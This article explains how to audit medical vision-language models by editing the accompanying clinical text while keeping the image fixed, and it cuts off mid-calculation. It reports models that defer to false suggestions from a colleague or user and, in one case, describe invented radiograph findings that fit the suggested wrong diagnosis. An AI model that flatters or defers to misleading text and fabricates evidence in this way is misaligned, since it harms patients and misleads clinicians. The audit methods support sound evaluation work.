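# Testing whether a multimodal medical model relies on clinical text instead of the image: audits by counterfactual text edits

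## How a text-edit audit works

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In medicine, the image may be a chest radiograph, a photograph of a skin lesion or a scan of the retina, and it usually comes with clinical text. This text can include the indication (the referring doctor's reason for the examination), the patient's history, earlier reports, draft notes, and metadata (structured fields such as age, sex, site or the source of the image). When the model gives the right diagnosis, its answer may rest on the image, the text or both. In a text-edit audit, the researcher tests this by keeping the image fixed, changing only the text, and measuring how the answer changes.

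In an invented case, a radiograph shows fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion), and the model has to pick the most likely finding from a list that also includes pneumothorax (air in the same space), pneumonia and fracture. Three versions of the indication accompany the same radiograph.

| Version | Text beside the radiograph |
|---|---|
| Original | 67-year-old woman, breathless for three days, reduced breath sounds at the left base. |
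| Control edit | Woman aged 67 with reduced breath sounds at the left base; three days of breathlessness. |
| Counterfactual edit | 67-year-old woman, suddenly breathless after insertion of a central line, reduced breath sounds at the left base. |

A control edit changes the text in a way that should not alter the answer. In this example it is a paraphrase, but a neutral metadata field or a reliable note can also serve as one. A counterfactual edit changes the text to imply a different answer while the image stays the same. Here the edited text describes sudden breathlessness after insertion of a central line, a catheter in a large vein. This suggests a pneumothorax, because the needle can puncture the lung on the way in, but the film still shows the effusion.

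An audit compares the model's output on each edited input with its output on a baseline input, which is either the image alone or the image with its original text. Using the image alone shows what the model can do without any words, while including the original text is closer to ordinary use. Studies use different baselines, so their numbers are not interchangeable. The invented case uses the image with its original text.

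If the original text had read "known left effusion, follow-up", it would have contained the answer that the model should get from the image. This is called label leakage. "Shortcut" is a broader term for any cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't the evidence being tested. For example, a hospital's name is a shortcut if that hospital happens to send sicker patients.

There are reasons to expect a trained model to rely on text. Most VLMs join an image encoder to a language model that has already trained on trillions of pieces of text, far more data than the encoder saw. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical analysis in which that imbalance produces a preference for text. One sentence can also state what an image spreads over hundreds of tokens (the units a model processes), and training reinforces whichever input helps predict the label. *When Language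 Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the number of tokens by feeding an audio model the same sound tokens ten times over. In the last layers, the attention on an average text token rose from 1.16 to 8.70 times the attention on an average sound token. However, attention is an internal weighting, and Wu and colleagues do not treat it as a causal measure of what decides an answer.

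Accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on the image, because a model can score well without it. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. A small text-only model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat all the leading multimodal models on the held-out test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Models with similar scores can also differ in how much they use the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), removing the images from a benchmark of New England Journal of Medicine cases lowered GPT-5's score from 80.89 to 67.56, and models with similar full-input scores diverged sharply. Removing the image mostly measures how much a benchmark requires it, whereas a counterfactual text edit tests what a model does when image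 and text are both present and disagree.

The method descends from work on language models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to test items that would usually change the right answer. Models did markedly worse on these contrast sets than on the original items. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed from software engineering the practice of testing a program only by its inputs and outputs. Their invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, and their directional expectation tests make one that should shift it in a known direction. Control and counterfactual edits are similar to these, but a text-edit audit scores the model differently from a contrast set. The edit in a contrast set changes the right answer, so the model should follow it.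 In a text-edit audit the image and the right answer stay the same, so a model that follows the edited text is wrong. As Gardner and colleagues cautioned about their own tests, an audit can expose a failure, but passing it does not prove there is none, since nobody can write every edit.

### From cases to paired answers

The first step is to choose cases in which the finding is really on the image. For *MC-CXR*, a benchmark of 240 chest X-ray cases, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) admitted only studies labelled with a single confident abnormality or no finding, then had a radiologist confirm each one on the film. The radiologist overrode the dataset's label in 26 cases (10.8%). Without this step, an audit would count many labelling errors as model errors. The radiologist also chose one alternative answer per case that was clinically plausible but absent from the current report. Choosing this answer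 in advance lets the audit check whether later errors move toward it.

Next the researcher keeps the image, the question, the answer options and their order, and the decoding settings fixed, and changes only the text under study. The prompt in *MC-CXR* tells the model to act as a radiologist, lists twelve findings by letter and asks for only one capital letter. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which audits whether models can tell real medical images from synthetic ones, uses the same prompt on both sides of a comparison so that its phrasing cannot explain a change in the model's answer.

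The auditor then edits the text. Narrower edits make it easier to tell which words changed the model's answer. A clinician can rewrite one finding, as in *MC-CXR*. Chiu and colleagues change a single metadata field. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, swap in the text of another patient with the opposite diagnosis, which requires no writing but also changes age, history and style. A language model can also write the edits. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o produce one description that supports the right answer and another, similar in sentence structure, that supports a wrong one.

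The control edit should be about as large as the counterfactual edit, because otherwise the two differ in more than meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) builds paraphrases of medical vignettes to match each targeted edit in the number of tokens changed. This is easy when the edit changes one token out of 58, but very hard when it rewrites more than half the vignette. In those cases, the paraphrases that missed the target size were always too small. An undersized control understates how many answers change from rewording alone, so the counterfactual edit appears to have a larger effect than it does. To neutralise a metadata field, Chiu and colleagues use the simpler method of setting its value to "Unknown" instead of deleting it, which leaves the record's layout intact.

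Before the edits are used to test a model, someone needs to check that a clinician would believe the text and that it implies only the intended answer. For *MC-CXR*, a second radiologist reviewed the misleading texts of 51 cases. The rewritten indications and prior reports implied the intended label in all 51, but the radiologist confirmed the alternative answer as plausible in only 31, with 16 equivocal and 4 doubtful. Five of the rewritten prior reports also raised concern about an unintended finding. Some of this checking can be automated. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model can mark an edit as infeasible, and each rewrite must pass mechanical checks, including one that its length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original.

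Leakage needs a separate check, and the simplest is to run the model on the text without the image. Deng and colleagues did this for their edits on everyday photographs. From the text alone, GPT-4o answered 90% of questions correctly with the supporting descriptions and 18% with the contradicting ones, so the texts conveyed their intended meanings. Running the same check on the original clinical text shows whether it reveals the answer. If it does, a correct baseline answer doesn't show that the model read the image, and replacing one stated diagnosis with another mostly tests whether the model copies the text.

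After the run, a parser extracts an answer from each response. Restrepo and colleagues search for patterns in the text, because models that should answer yes or no sometimes write a whole sentence. Lee and colleagues count any response without a valid letter as wrong. These rules can change the result. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), a study of bowel-tissue images, had applied different extraction rules to the method under test and the comparison methods, and correcting the mismatch removed an apparent advantage at the external hospital. An audit should therefore use one parser throughout. It should also count invalid answers separately, to distinguish edits that make the model hedge from edits that change its diagnosis.

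### The measures

For case $i$, let $y_i$ be the right answer, $z_i$ the answer that the counterfactual text implies, and $a_i(e)$ the model's answer under text version $e$, with the image fixed. Let $C$ be the set of cases that the model answers correctly on the baseline input. The harmful flip rate is the share of these that become wrong after the edit:

$$\text{HFR}(e) = \frac{|\{i \in C : a_i(e) \neq y_i\}|}{|C|}$$

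Papers also call it the negative flip rate or the switch-to-wrong rate, and the denominator is worth checking because it varies. Restrepo and colleagues divide by all cases, including those the model got wrong at baseline, which gives a lower rate for the same flips. Dividing by $C$ makes the rate sensitive to single flips when $C$ is small. Across the ten models in *MC-CXR*, $C$ ranged from 20 to 86 cases, and with 20 cases one flip changes the rate by five percentage points.

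Directional agreement is the share of harmful flips that land on the implied answer:

$$\text{DA}(e) = \frac{|\{i \in C : a_i(e) = z_i\}|}{|\{i \in C : a_i(e) \neq y_i\}|}$$

The share of wrong answers that match the label implied by the edited text distinguishes a model that follows the text from one that the edit merely disrupts. This measure is useless when there are only two possible answers, because every valid wrong answer is then the implied one. With twelve options, errors spread evenly over the eleven wrong labels would match the implied label about 9% of the time.

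The net flip rate subtracts the flips that rewording alone produces:

$$\text{Net} = \text{HFR}(\text{counterfactual}) - \text{HFR}(\text{control})$$

All of these ignore movement that stops short of a new answer. If the probability of pneumothorax climbs from 0.05 to 0.45 and effusion stays ahead, nothing flips. Where the model exposes its probabilities, the change in the probability of an answer $a$ captures the shift:

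$$\Delta p_i(a) = P(a \mid \text{image}_i, \text{counterfactual text}_i) - P(a \mid \text{baseline input}_i)$$

Restrepo and colleagues measure such probabilities for "yes" and "no" at the first token of the response. This suits short answers, but when a model reasons at length before answering, there is no single token at which to measure them.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit uses 200 radiographs and the model answers 150 correctly at baseline. The control edit flips 12 of the 150 to wrong, a harmful flip rate of 8%. The counterfactual edit flips 60, or 40%, and 48 of those 60 land on the implied answer, so directional agreement is 80%. The net flip rate is 32 points. (Divided by all 200 cases, the counterfactual rate would be 30% instead of 40%.)

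Because every case went through both edits, the 150 can be sorted by what happened under each.

| | Wrong under control | Right under control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong under counterfactual | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Right under counterfactual | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 138 | 150 |

The 84 cases that survived both edits and the 6 that failed both say nothing about which edit does more damage. The evidence lies in the other 60. If the two edits were equally disruptive, these should divide roughly 30 to 30, and they divide 54 to 6. McNemar's test measures that imbalance:

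$$\chi^2 = \frac{(54-6)^2}{54+6} = \frac{2304}{60} = 38.4$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 38.4 less than once in a billion audits, so the counterfactual edit almost certainly does more harm than the control. The statistic does not measure the size of the effect, which is 32 points (95% interval roughly 23 to 41), or explain why the answers changed. When the two edits give different results in fewer than about 25 cases, auditors usually use an exact binomial test instead.

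Pairing matters because radiographs differ in difficulty. If one set of films received the control edit and another the counterfactual, a run of faint effusions in the second set could be mistaken for an effect of the text. Pairing usually improves precision as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that it reduces the variance of a difference by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that on a 164-question coding test, pairing combined with averaging repeated answers cut the smallest detectable gap between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. In the invented audit, pairing lowers the standard error only from 4.6 points to 4.5, because the same films rarely failed under both edits, but it still protects against differences in difficulty between sets of films. The test also assumes that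 the pairs are independent, which several films from one patient would not be.

### When the same input gives different answers

The calculation above assumes each answer is fixed, but many models sometimes change their answer when rerun on the same input. This happens even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make them always choose the likeliest next token. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of finding patient identifiers in clinical notes, attributes this in cloud-served models to rounding in parallel arithmetic, requests being routed to different hardware, and a single early token changing everything after it. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), between 16.3% and 37.2% of 43 clips changed label across repeated runs, depending on the configuration. Lee and colleagues reran two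 of their misleading-text conditions on 73 cases with GPT-5.5, and 5 predictions changed in one condition and 8 in the other, though the provider may have updated the model between runs.

Given those figures, the 8% flip rate under the control edit might have nothing to do with the paraphrase. Running the unchanged baseline text a second time would show how many answers flip with no edit at all. If 9 of the 150 do (6%), rewording accounts for about two of the eight percentage points. Instability also affects which cases are selected. Some of the 150 were lucky guesses that would have failed on another run, and they inflate the flip rate under any edit. Subtracting the control rate removes much of this inflation, which is a good reason to report the net figure even when the control edit looks harmless.

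The better remedy is to ask each question several times and compare each case's average score under the two texts. In Miller's example, where answers are scored right or wrong and difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times halves the variance of the overall score. More repeats can remove at most two thirds of that variance, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature only to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. If a system runs at temperature zero in the clinic, the audit should use that setting too, but still ask each question more than once.

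### What a flip can support

When a text edit flips the model's answer, the minimal conclusion is that the text affects the answer. A single flip on a single run barely supports even that. The 54-to-6 split does support it, and the inference is causal because the researcher changed only the text.

That the text outweighs the image is a stronger claim, and a high flip rate does not establish it. One has to know what the model would answer from each source alone. Deng and colleagues take only the cases where the image-only and text-only answers differ, then ask which of the two the model gives when it has both. With $p_{\text{txt}}$ and $p_{\text{img}}$ as the shares of answers that match each source, their text preference ratio is

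$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

and a value above one half means that the text wins more often than the image. In the worked example 90 of the 150 answers held firm against the counterfactual edit, so a large and highly significant effect of text is compatible with the image prevailing in most cases. The balance also depends on the strength of the material. A blunt sentence beside a faint shadow is not a fair contest, and a fuller comparison would keep the text and change the image as well.

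A flip rate cannot show whether the text should have changed the model's answer. The word "harmful" in harmful flip rate reflects Lee and colleagues' explicit rule that the finding on the current image is the right answer, whatever the accompanying text implies. How much the text should influence the answer is a clinical question, and radiologists read the indication for good reason. If the film plainly shows an effusion and no pneumothorax, answering "pneumothorax" because of a sentence about a central line is a mistake, however much weight text should get. But the same sentence is a reason to suspect a small pneumothorax when the film is too poor to rule one out.

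## Adding a wrong suggestion to cases the model had answered from the image

Auditors can exclude most films that are too poor to settle the diagnosis by keeping only the cases that the model has already answered correctly from the image alone. They then add text that points to a different answer. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) did this with the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, an online quiz that gives one clinical image, a question and five possible answers per case. Nature Communications published the study in June 2026, by then with eight models and 1,090 cases. The figures below come from the 2024 revision of the preprint and mostly concern GPT-4V Turbo, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in April 2023. They are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but later studies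 still use the same basic design.

### Image alone, text alone, and both

The model answered each of 945 image-quiz cases three times: with the image alone, with the text alone and with both. It did better with the text alone (48% correct) than with the image alone (37%), and best with both (63%). Guessing would give 20%.

Buckley and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by the length of their text, which ranges from 4 words ("What is the diagnosis?") to 128. In the group with the shortest text, the model did no better with both inputs than with the image alone. In the group with the longest, adding the image to the text did not measurably improve accuracy. Each step up in length raised accuracy by a relative 10.2%, which compounds to a factor of about 2.4 over nine steps. The other three models gained between 8.9% and 11.8% per step.

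The human comparison comes from the quiz's respondents, with a median of about 90,000 answers per question. They scored 49% overall and did no better on cases with longer text. GPT-4V Turbo trailed them on the shortest cases and overtook them after the third text-length group. Because each length group contains different cases, the steady human accuracy doesn't establish that people rely on the image while the model relies on the text. If the journal's editors write more when an image is harder to interpret, human accuracy could stay flat even though every reader used the text. Studies that show radiologists the same film with and without a clinical history test more directly whether people use the text.

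Newer models do better on the quiz, though text still carries much of the score for most of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, gave 200 cases to four models of 2025. Claude 4 Opus scored 54% from the image, 89% from the text and 92% from both. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 91.5%, 92.5% and 94%. Scores like these last three cannot show which input the model used. (The quiz is also public, so some of these scores may reflect memory of the cases.)

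### The colleague and the vignette

GPT-4V Turbo had answered 348 cases correctly from the image alone. For each of these, Buckley and colleagues tested two counterfactual edits for each of the four wrong options, which gave 1,392 responses for each kind of edit. One edit was a sentence saying that an "esteemed colleague" had taken the patient's history and thought the symptoms fitted the wrong diagnosis. The other was a fictional patient vignette written by GPT-4, which was told that the vignette should strongly suggest the wrong diagnosis.

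The colleague's sentence cut accuracy from 100% to 27%, a harmful flip rate of 73%. The model chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% of responses and another wrong option in only 5.2%. Directional agreement is therefore about 93%, compared with 25% if the errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong options. The vignette cut accuracy further, to 6.8%, and the model again mostly chose the disease the text implied.

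One chest radiograph, of a 23-year-old man after a car accident, showed a pneumothorax. When the colleague suggested aortic dissection, the model reported that the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, was widened, which is a classic sign of dissection. When the colleague suggested a ruptured diaphragm, it reported disruption of the left diaphragm. It accepted all four wrong suggestions for this radiograph and usually described the image to match. It rejected all four wrong suggestions for a photograph of a Becker's nevus, a dark, hairy patch of skin.

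### How much of the fall is due to the text

Buckley and colleagues kept only the cases that the model got right, so the starting accuracy of 100% does not measure its skill. Even a model that guessed at random would have started there. In a rerun with no edit, the model would miss some of the cases it had first guessed correctly, and they note in the preprint that GPT-4V's answers varied, often between two of the options.

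It is possible to put a limit on this loss. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers case $i$ correctly from the image on any one run. A case enters the test with probability $p_i$, and a second run gets it right with the same probability, so the expected accuracy of the second run is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i \approx 0.37$$

The right-hand side is the model's image-only accuracy over all $N = 945$ cases. Accuracy on a rerun would fall to that value only if every case were equally uncertain, and would stay at 100% if the model always gave the same answer to each case. It would probably be closer to 100%. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, ran a frontier model twice on 60 image questions from the Italian State Examination for physicians, and 3 answers changed (5%). Both edits pushed accuracy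 below 37%, which is lower than rerun noise alone should take it. Noise also would not explain why the errors landed on the colleague's diagnosis.

The design lacks a control edit. The baseline input is the image with no clinical text, so each counterfactual edit changes two things at once by adding text that is also wrong. A matching control would have the colleague take a history without naming a diagnosis, or use a vignette of the same length that fits all five options.

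In *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Basu and colleagues, 2026), two small medical models explained their answers to radiology questions, then received their own unaltered explanations as evidence. Compared with the image alone, this changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's. Once some text was present, paraphrasing it changed only 1.7% and 2.8%, so a paraphrase is too weak a control when the baseline has no text. Genuine clinical information can also do harm. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports that, across seven models, adding it to images often corrected wrong diagnoses but also often made right ones wrong. Even if a neutral sentence accounted for 18 points of GPT-4V Turbo's flip rate, the colleague's suggestion would still have a net flip rate of about 55 points.

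The preprint's 24% to 29% interval around the 27% is also too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if the 1,392 answers were independent, but they aren't, because each image was used for four of them.

### A person's opinion and a patient's symptoms

The vignette gives clinical facts and leaves the model to draw the conclusion, whereas the colleague states a conclusion with no facts beyond the claim that a history exists. A model that changes its answer for the colleague may be deferring to a person, which researchers call sycophancy when it lowers accuracy. The vignette hurt performance more, but it was also longer and more specific, so the gap between 27% and 6.8% does not show that facts sway the model more than opinions do.

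One can separate the two by keeping the words fixed and changing only who they are attributed to. Bhowal and colleagues altered one clinical detail in each model's explanation and gave the same text back under four labels. The table shows how often the answer changed from the one given with the image and the original explanation.

| Label on the same altered text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
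| Evidence | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| Your own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

Neither model seemed to defer strongly to authority. The note's content accounted for nearly all of the shift in MedGemma's answers, and the student's note had only slightly less effect than the radiologist's. LLaVA-Med changed its answer less often when the text had a named source, and the source's seniority made no significant difference.

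Larger assistants gave a different result in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026), which tested five models, among them ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 image cases and 100 text cases. Each case appeared once with no cue, once with a sentence saying that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis, and once with a specialist radiologist's statement that the finding was consistent with that diagnosis. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% without a cue and from 28.5% to 44.0% with the radiologist's statement. These figures cover all 200 cases, not only those answered correctly at first, so selection does not inflate the drop. The odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.92 times as high with the radiologist's statement as with the unattributed sentence, though some of that difference may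 come from the statement's firmer wording.

The two studies may be compatible. Bhowal and colleagues used text that describes findings, which a model can weigh regardless of who reports them. Geduk and colleagues used a sentence that offers only a diagnosis, so it gives the model little evidence beyond the speaker's standing.

Deferring to a colleague can be reasonable. GPT-4V Turbo read these images correctly 37% of the time, and it was not told that it had answered the 348 test cases correctly. A colleague who has spoken to the patient would usually be more reliable. Because the colleague in the audit is always wrong, the audit measures how much weight the model gives to an opinion. The harm in a clinic would depend on how often real colleagues are wrong. These reasons for deferring do not justify the findings the model invented on the radiograph.

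### False suggestions to later models

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models with wrong suggestions from patients, medical students and physicians. GPT-4.1 gave the suggested answer 59.15% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.98%, while three of the four medical models ranged from 77% to 99%. The study kept only prompts that had worked in preliminary trials, which raises the rates. It also counted every answer that matched the suggestion, including errors the model would have made anyway. Without any suggestion, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 33.7% of questions, so the suggestions account for at least 25 points of its rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on 43.3%, so for it the minimum is under 3 points. The real effect is probably much larger, since few of those errors would happen to match the suggestion, but the rate alone can't establish that.

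Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on CT, MRI, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and pathology slides. The models averaged 51.3% on ordinary questions and 15.8% on questions containing an explicit false claim. GPT-4o, the only closed model, scored 64.0% and 34.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, had the best score on questions with a false claim, at 38.0%. Each set had 250 questions, but 67 of the ordinary questions concerned electrocardiograms, compared with 31 of those with a false claim, so the differences in score are not flip rates. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models available in late 2026.

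Other studies contradict the model after it has answered. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user insist on the opposite answer to yes/no questions about scans. Four open models of up to 8 billion parameters abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a fabricated prescription with the wrong answer as its diagnosis. The prescription raised the flip rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6% under one script, but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9% under another. The effects remained when Ahmed and colleagues repeated these comparisons on questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six, which directly addresses the problem of lucky guesses in Buckley and colleagues' design.

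Much of an objection's effect may not depend on its content. Felizzi and colleagues' model changed 62.5% of its answers when asked only whether it was sure, and 94.4% when told that three specialists agreed on another option. Compared with expressing doubt alone, naming a diagnosis adds about 32 percentage points. Under the invented consensus, every first change was to the specialists' option. A second frontier model, tested on a subset of 38 questions, changed its answer under the consensus only 34.2% of the time, so susceptibility varies a great deal. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) also found that patients who only disagreed changed a model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named an alternative.

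Seeing the image gave little protection against the consensus. When Felizzi and colleagues replaced the image with a blank white rectangle, the consensus overturned 98.1% of answers, about the same as with the real image. Models that stay closer to the image don't necessarily resist better either. Aranya and Desai compared six models in *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) and found that those least prone to hallucination were the most sycophantic.

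There is little evidence on how false histories affect the newest systems. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) includes one case whose history was written to conflict with the imaging, and tested seven systems on it, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. All seven chose the correct option, so an audit that scored only the chosen option would have recorded no errors, but expert graders failed three of the systems for misreading the image. The case had no version with a true history, so the false history may not have caused the misreadings.

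## Swapping in another patient's report

For the studies above, someone had to write each false suggestion. Restrepo and colleagues instead use real text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Their 2025 method, Selective Modality Shifting, also includes the reverse test, which keeps the text and replaces the image. If a model's answers change with the text but not with the image, they conclude that it relies on the text.

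The first test used six open models, two of them medical, on two yes/no tasks: judging whether a chest radiograph was abnormal (10,000 cases) and detecting glaucoma from a retinal scan (2,000 cases). Swapping the text lowered some models' accuracy to well below the 50% expected from guessing. On the chest radiographs, it changed more than three quarters of all of Qwen-2 VL's answers from right to wrong. Swapping the image had little effect. Many of the models also performed adequately with the text alone but much worse with the image alone.

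In May 2026 the same group published a follow-up that tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced. It used 1,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital. Half had exactly one of five findings, such as a pleural effusion or an enlarged heart, and the other half were labeled "No Finding". The table shows the share of answers counted as correct.

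| Input | Label counted as correct | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image and text | The one they share | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Original image, swapped text | The image's | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Swapped image, original text | The text's | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The group also tried a prompt that told the models to give the image priority over the text. It made no meaningful difference.

### Why the two swaps give one result

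The large effect of changing the text and the small effect of changing the image, shown in the last two rows, are the same finding. Swapping the text of a normal case pairs a normal film with abnormal text, and so does swapping the image of an abnormal case. Since half the cases are normal and half abnormal, both swaps produce the same mixture of conflicting pairs.

Only the scoring differs. After a text swap, the correct answer is the film's label. After an image swap, the group still counts the original label as correct, and that label now belongs to the text. If $s$ is the share of conflicting pairs in which the model sides with the text, then

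$$\text{Acc}(\text{text swap}) = 1 - s, \qquad \text{Acc}(\text{image swap}) = s$$

and the two scores must add up to about 1, as long as every response is a valid yes or no. They do: 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.17 + 0.82 = 0.99 for Gemini 3 Pro. The second experiment therefore can't serve as independent confirmation of the first. The scoring also conflicts with the group's own rule that the image decides the right answer when image and text disagree. By that rule, both models got 18% right after the image swap.

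A more useful comparison is between the first row and the last. The text is the same in both, but in one the film agrees with it and in the other the film contradicts it. The contradiction cost each model one percentage point. A model that never looked at the film and read the text with 82% accuracy would produce nearly the same table. (Some answers may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, so the film's effect on individual cases could be larger than one point.)

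This still doesn't show that the models found the right answer in the film and then discarded it. Buckley and colleagues kept only cases that their model had answered correctly from the image alone. Here the baseline input is the image with its original text, so a correct baseline answer may have come entirely from the text. If a model does little better than guess from the image alone, following the text is reasonable, and an instruction to prioritise the image doesn't give it better information. The poor image-only scores in the 2025 experiments suggest that weak vision explains part of the result for the open models. Models do get some information from chest films when no report is available. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), four systems given only a question and a film kept about half of their correct answers when the film was swapped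 for one with the opposite label.

The 2025 paper has a further result, on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Restrepo and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers. The error grew when they swapped the text. For LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2 the calibration curve turned upside down, so that the more confident answers were less often correct.

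Most of this follows from the text swap itself. Suppose a model uses only the text and is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. With swapped text it is just as confident but matches the film's label only 10% of the time, so its calibration gap grows from zero to 80 points. The inverted curves also show that those two models remained confident when the film and the text disagreed. A model could instead follow the text but lower its confidence because of the conflict.

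### When the text is the source of the label

The larger problem is that the right answers came from the radiologists' reports. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe labelling 377,110 images without having anyone reread them. Two rule-based programs searched each report for mentions of 14 categories and checked whether the radiologist had affirmed, denied or expressed uncertainty about them. The programs used the impression, a short summary within the report, or the findings section if there was no impression. A report that reads "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" gets the label "No Finding".

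If the model receives the same report that the labels were extracted from, this is direct label leakage, and swapping in another patient's report gives the model that patient's labels instead.

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, measured how much the kind of text matters. They trained classifiers on 15,000 examinations from another collection to predict the same five findings, again with labels taken from the reports. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case with the finding above a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

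| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 |
| Findings and impression | 0.979 |
| Findings and impression, with the findings' names and synonyms removed | 0.973 |
| Two images, findings and impression | 0.953 |

The indication, which is written before anyone reads the film, helps predict the label but is far from enough to determine it. The full report predicts the label almost perfectly. Deleting the names of the findings barely lowers its score, because the remaining text still describes their location, severity and treatment. Adding the images to the report made this classifier slightly worse. The image encoder was trained only on everyday photographs, so the images' score of 0.694 understates what the films contain, but a better encoder could add very little to a report that already predicts its own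 label at 0.979.

It therefore matters which text the models in the swap experiments saw. For the chest films in 2025, Restrepo and colleagues say they used the radiology reports, from which they removed uncertain labels. They add that some records in their two datasets give no clear diagnosis, so the leak may not affect every case. The follow-up is less clear. In it, the group defines the text as the indication or history, but then describes the swap as replacing a patient's history with another patient's report. They also justify treating the image as the deciding evidence by calling the report a downstream interpretation of the image.

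The scores suggest that the text included more than an indication, which is written before the radiologist sees the film. When film and text disagreed, the two commercial models gave the answer that matched the text's label 82% of the time, so the text must have revealed its label at least about that often. *Indication as Prior Knowledge for Multimodal Disease Classification in Chest Radiographs* (Jacenków, O'Neil and Tsaftaris, 2022) trained a language model to predict the MIMIC-CXR labels from the indication alone. The model reached an AUROC of 0.726 for "No Finding", which corresponds to about 66% accuracy on a balanced set if its scores are roughly normally distributed. By comparison, 82% is high, but the gap isn't proof, because GPT-5 interprets text much better than a 2022 classifier and the follow-up's cases are more clear-cut.

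Jacenków and colleagues had also tried a swap, using only indications. Their full model, which took both the film and the indication as input, scored 0.878 across all 14 labels. Replacing medical terms with synonyms, as a control, lowered the score to 0.869. An empty indication lowered it to 0.846, and an indication from a patient who shared none of the film's findings lowered it to 0.800. The wrong indication therefore lowered the score by about 8 points, of which 3 came from losing the right indication and nearly 5 from the misleading content of the wrong one.

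The 2022 model's performance did drop, but it still ranked most cases correctly, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro went from mostly right to mostly wrong. Leakage would explain the contrast. Training might also explain it, because the 2022 model had learned from over 200,000 examples how much weight to give an indication, while the general-purpose models had to work this out from the prompt. Testing the same model with swapped indications and with swapped full reports would separate these explanations.

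Neither of the two Selective Modality Shifting studies has a control for the text swap. The natural control is a report from a different patient with the *same* diagnosis, which would introduce the same mismatches in age, history and style without changing the implied answer. Without it, we can't tell how many answers changed only because the report no longer fitted the patient. That number is probably small for the commercial models, since a model that was merely confused should drift towards 50%, and these fell to 18% and 17%.

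### How many answers flipped

The 2025 paper divides harmful flips by all cases, whereas the follow-up divides them by the cases that the model answered correctly at baseline.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so at least 66% of all cases went from right to wrong. Only 83% were right to begin with, which gives a harmful flip rate under the 2026 formula of at least

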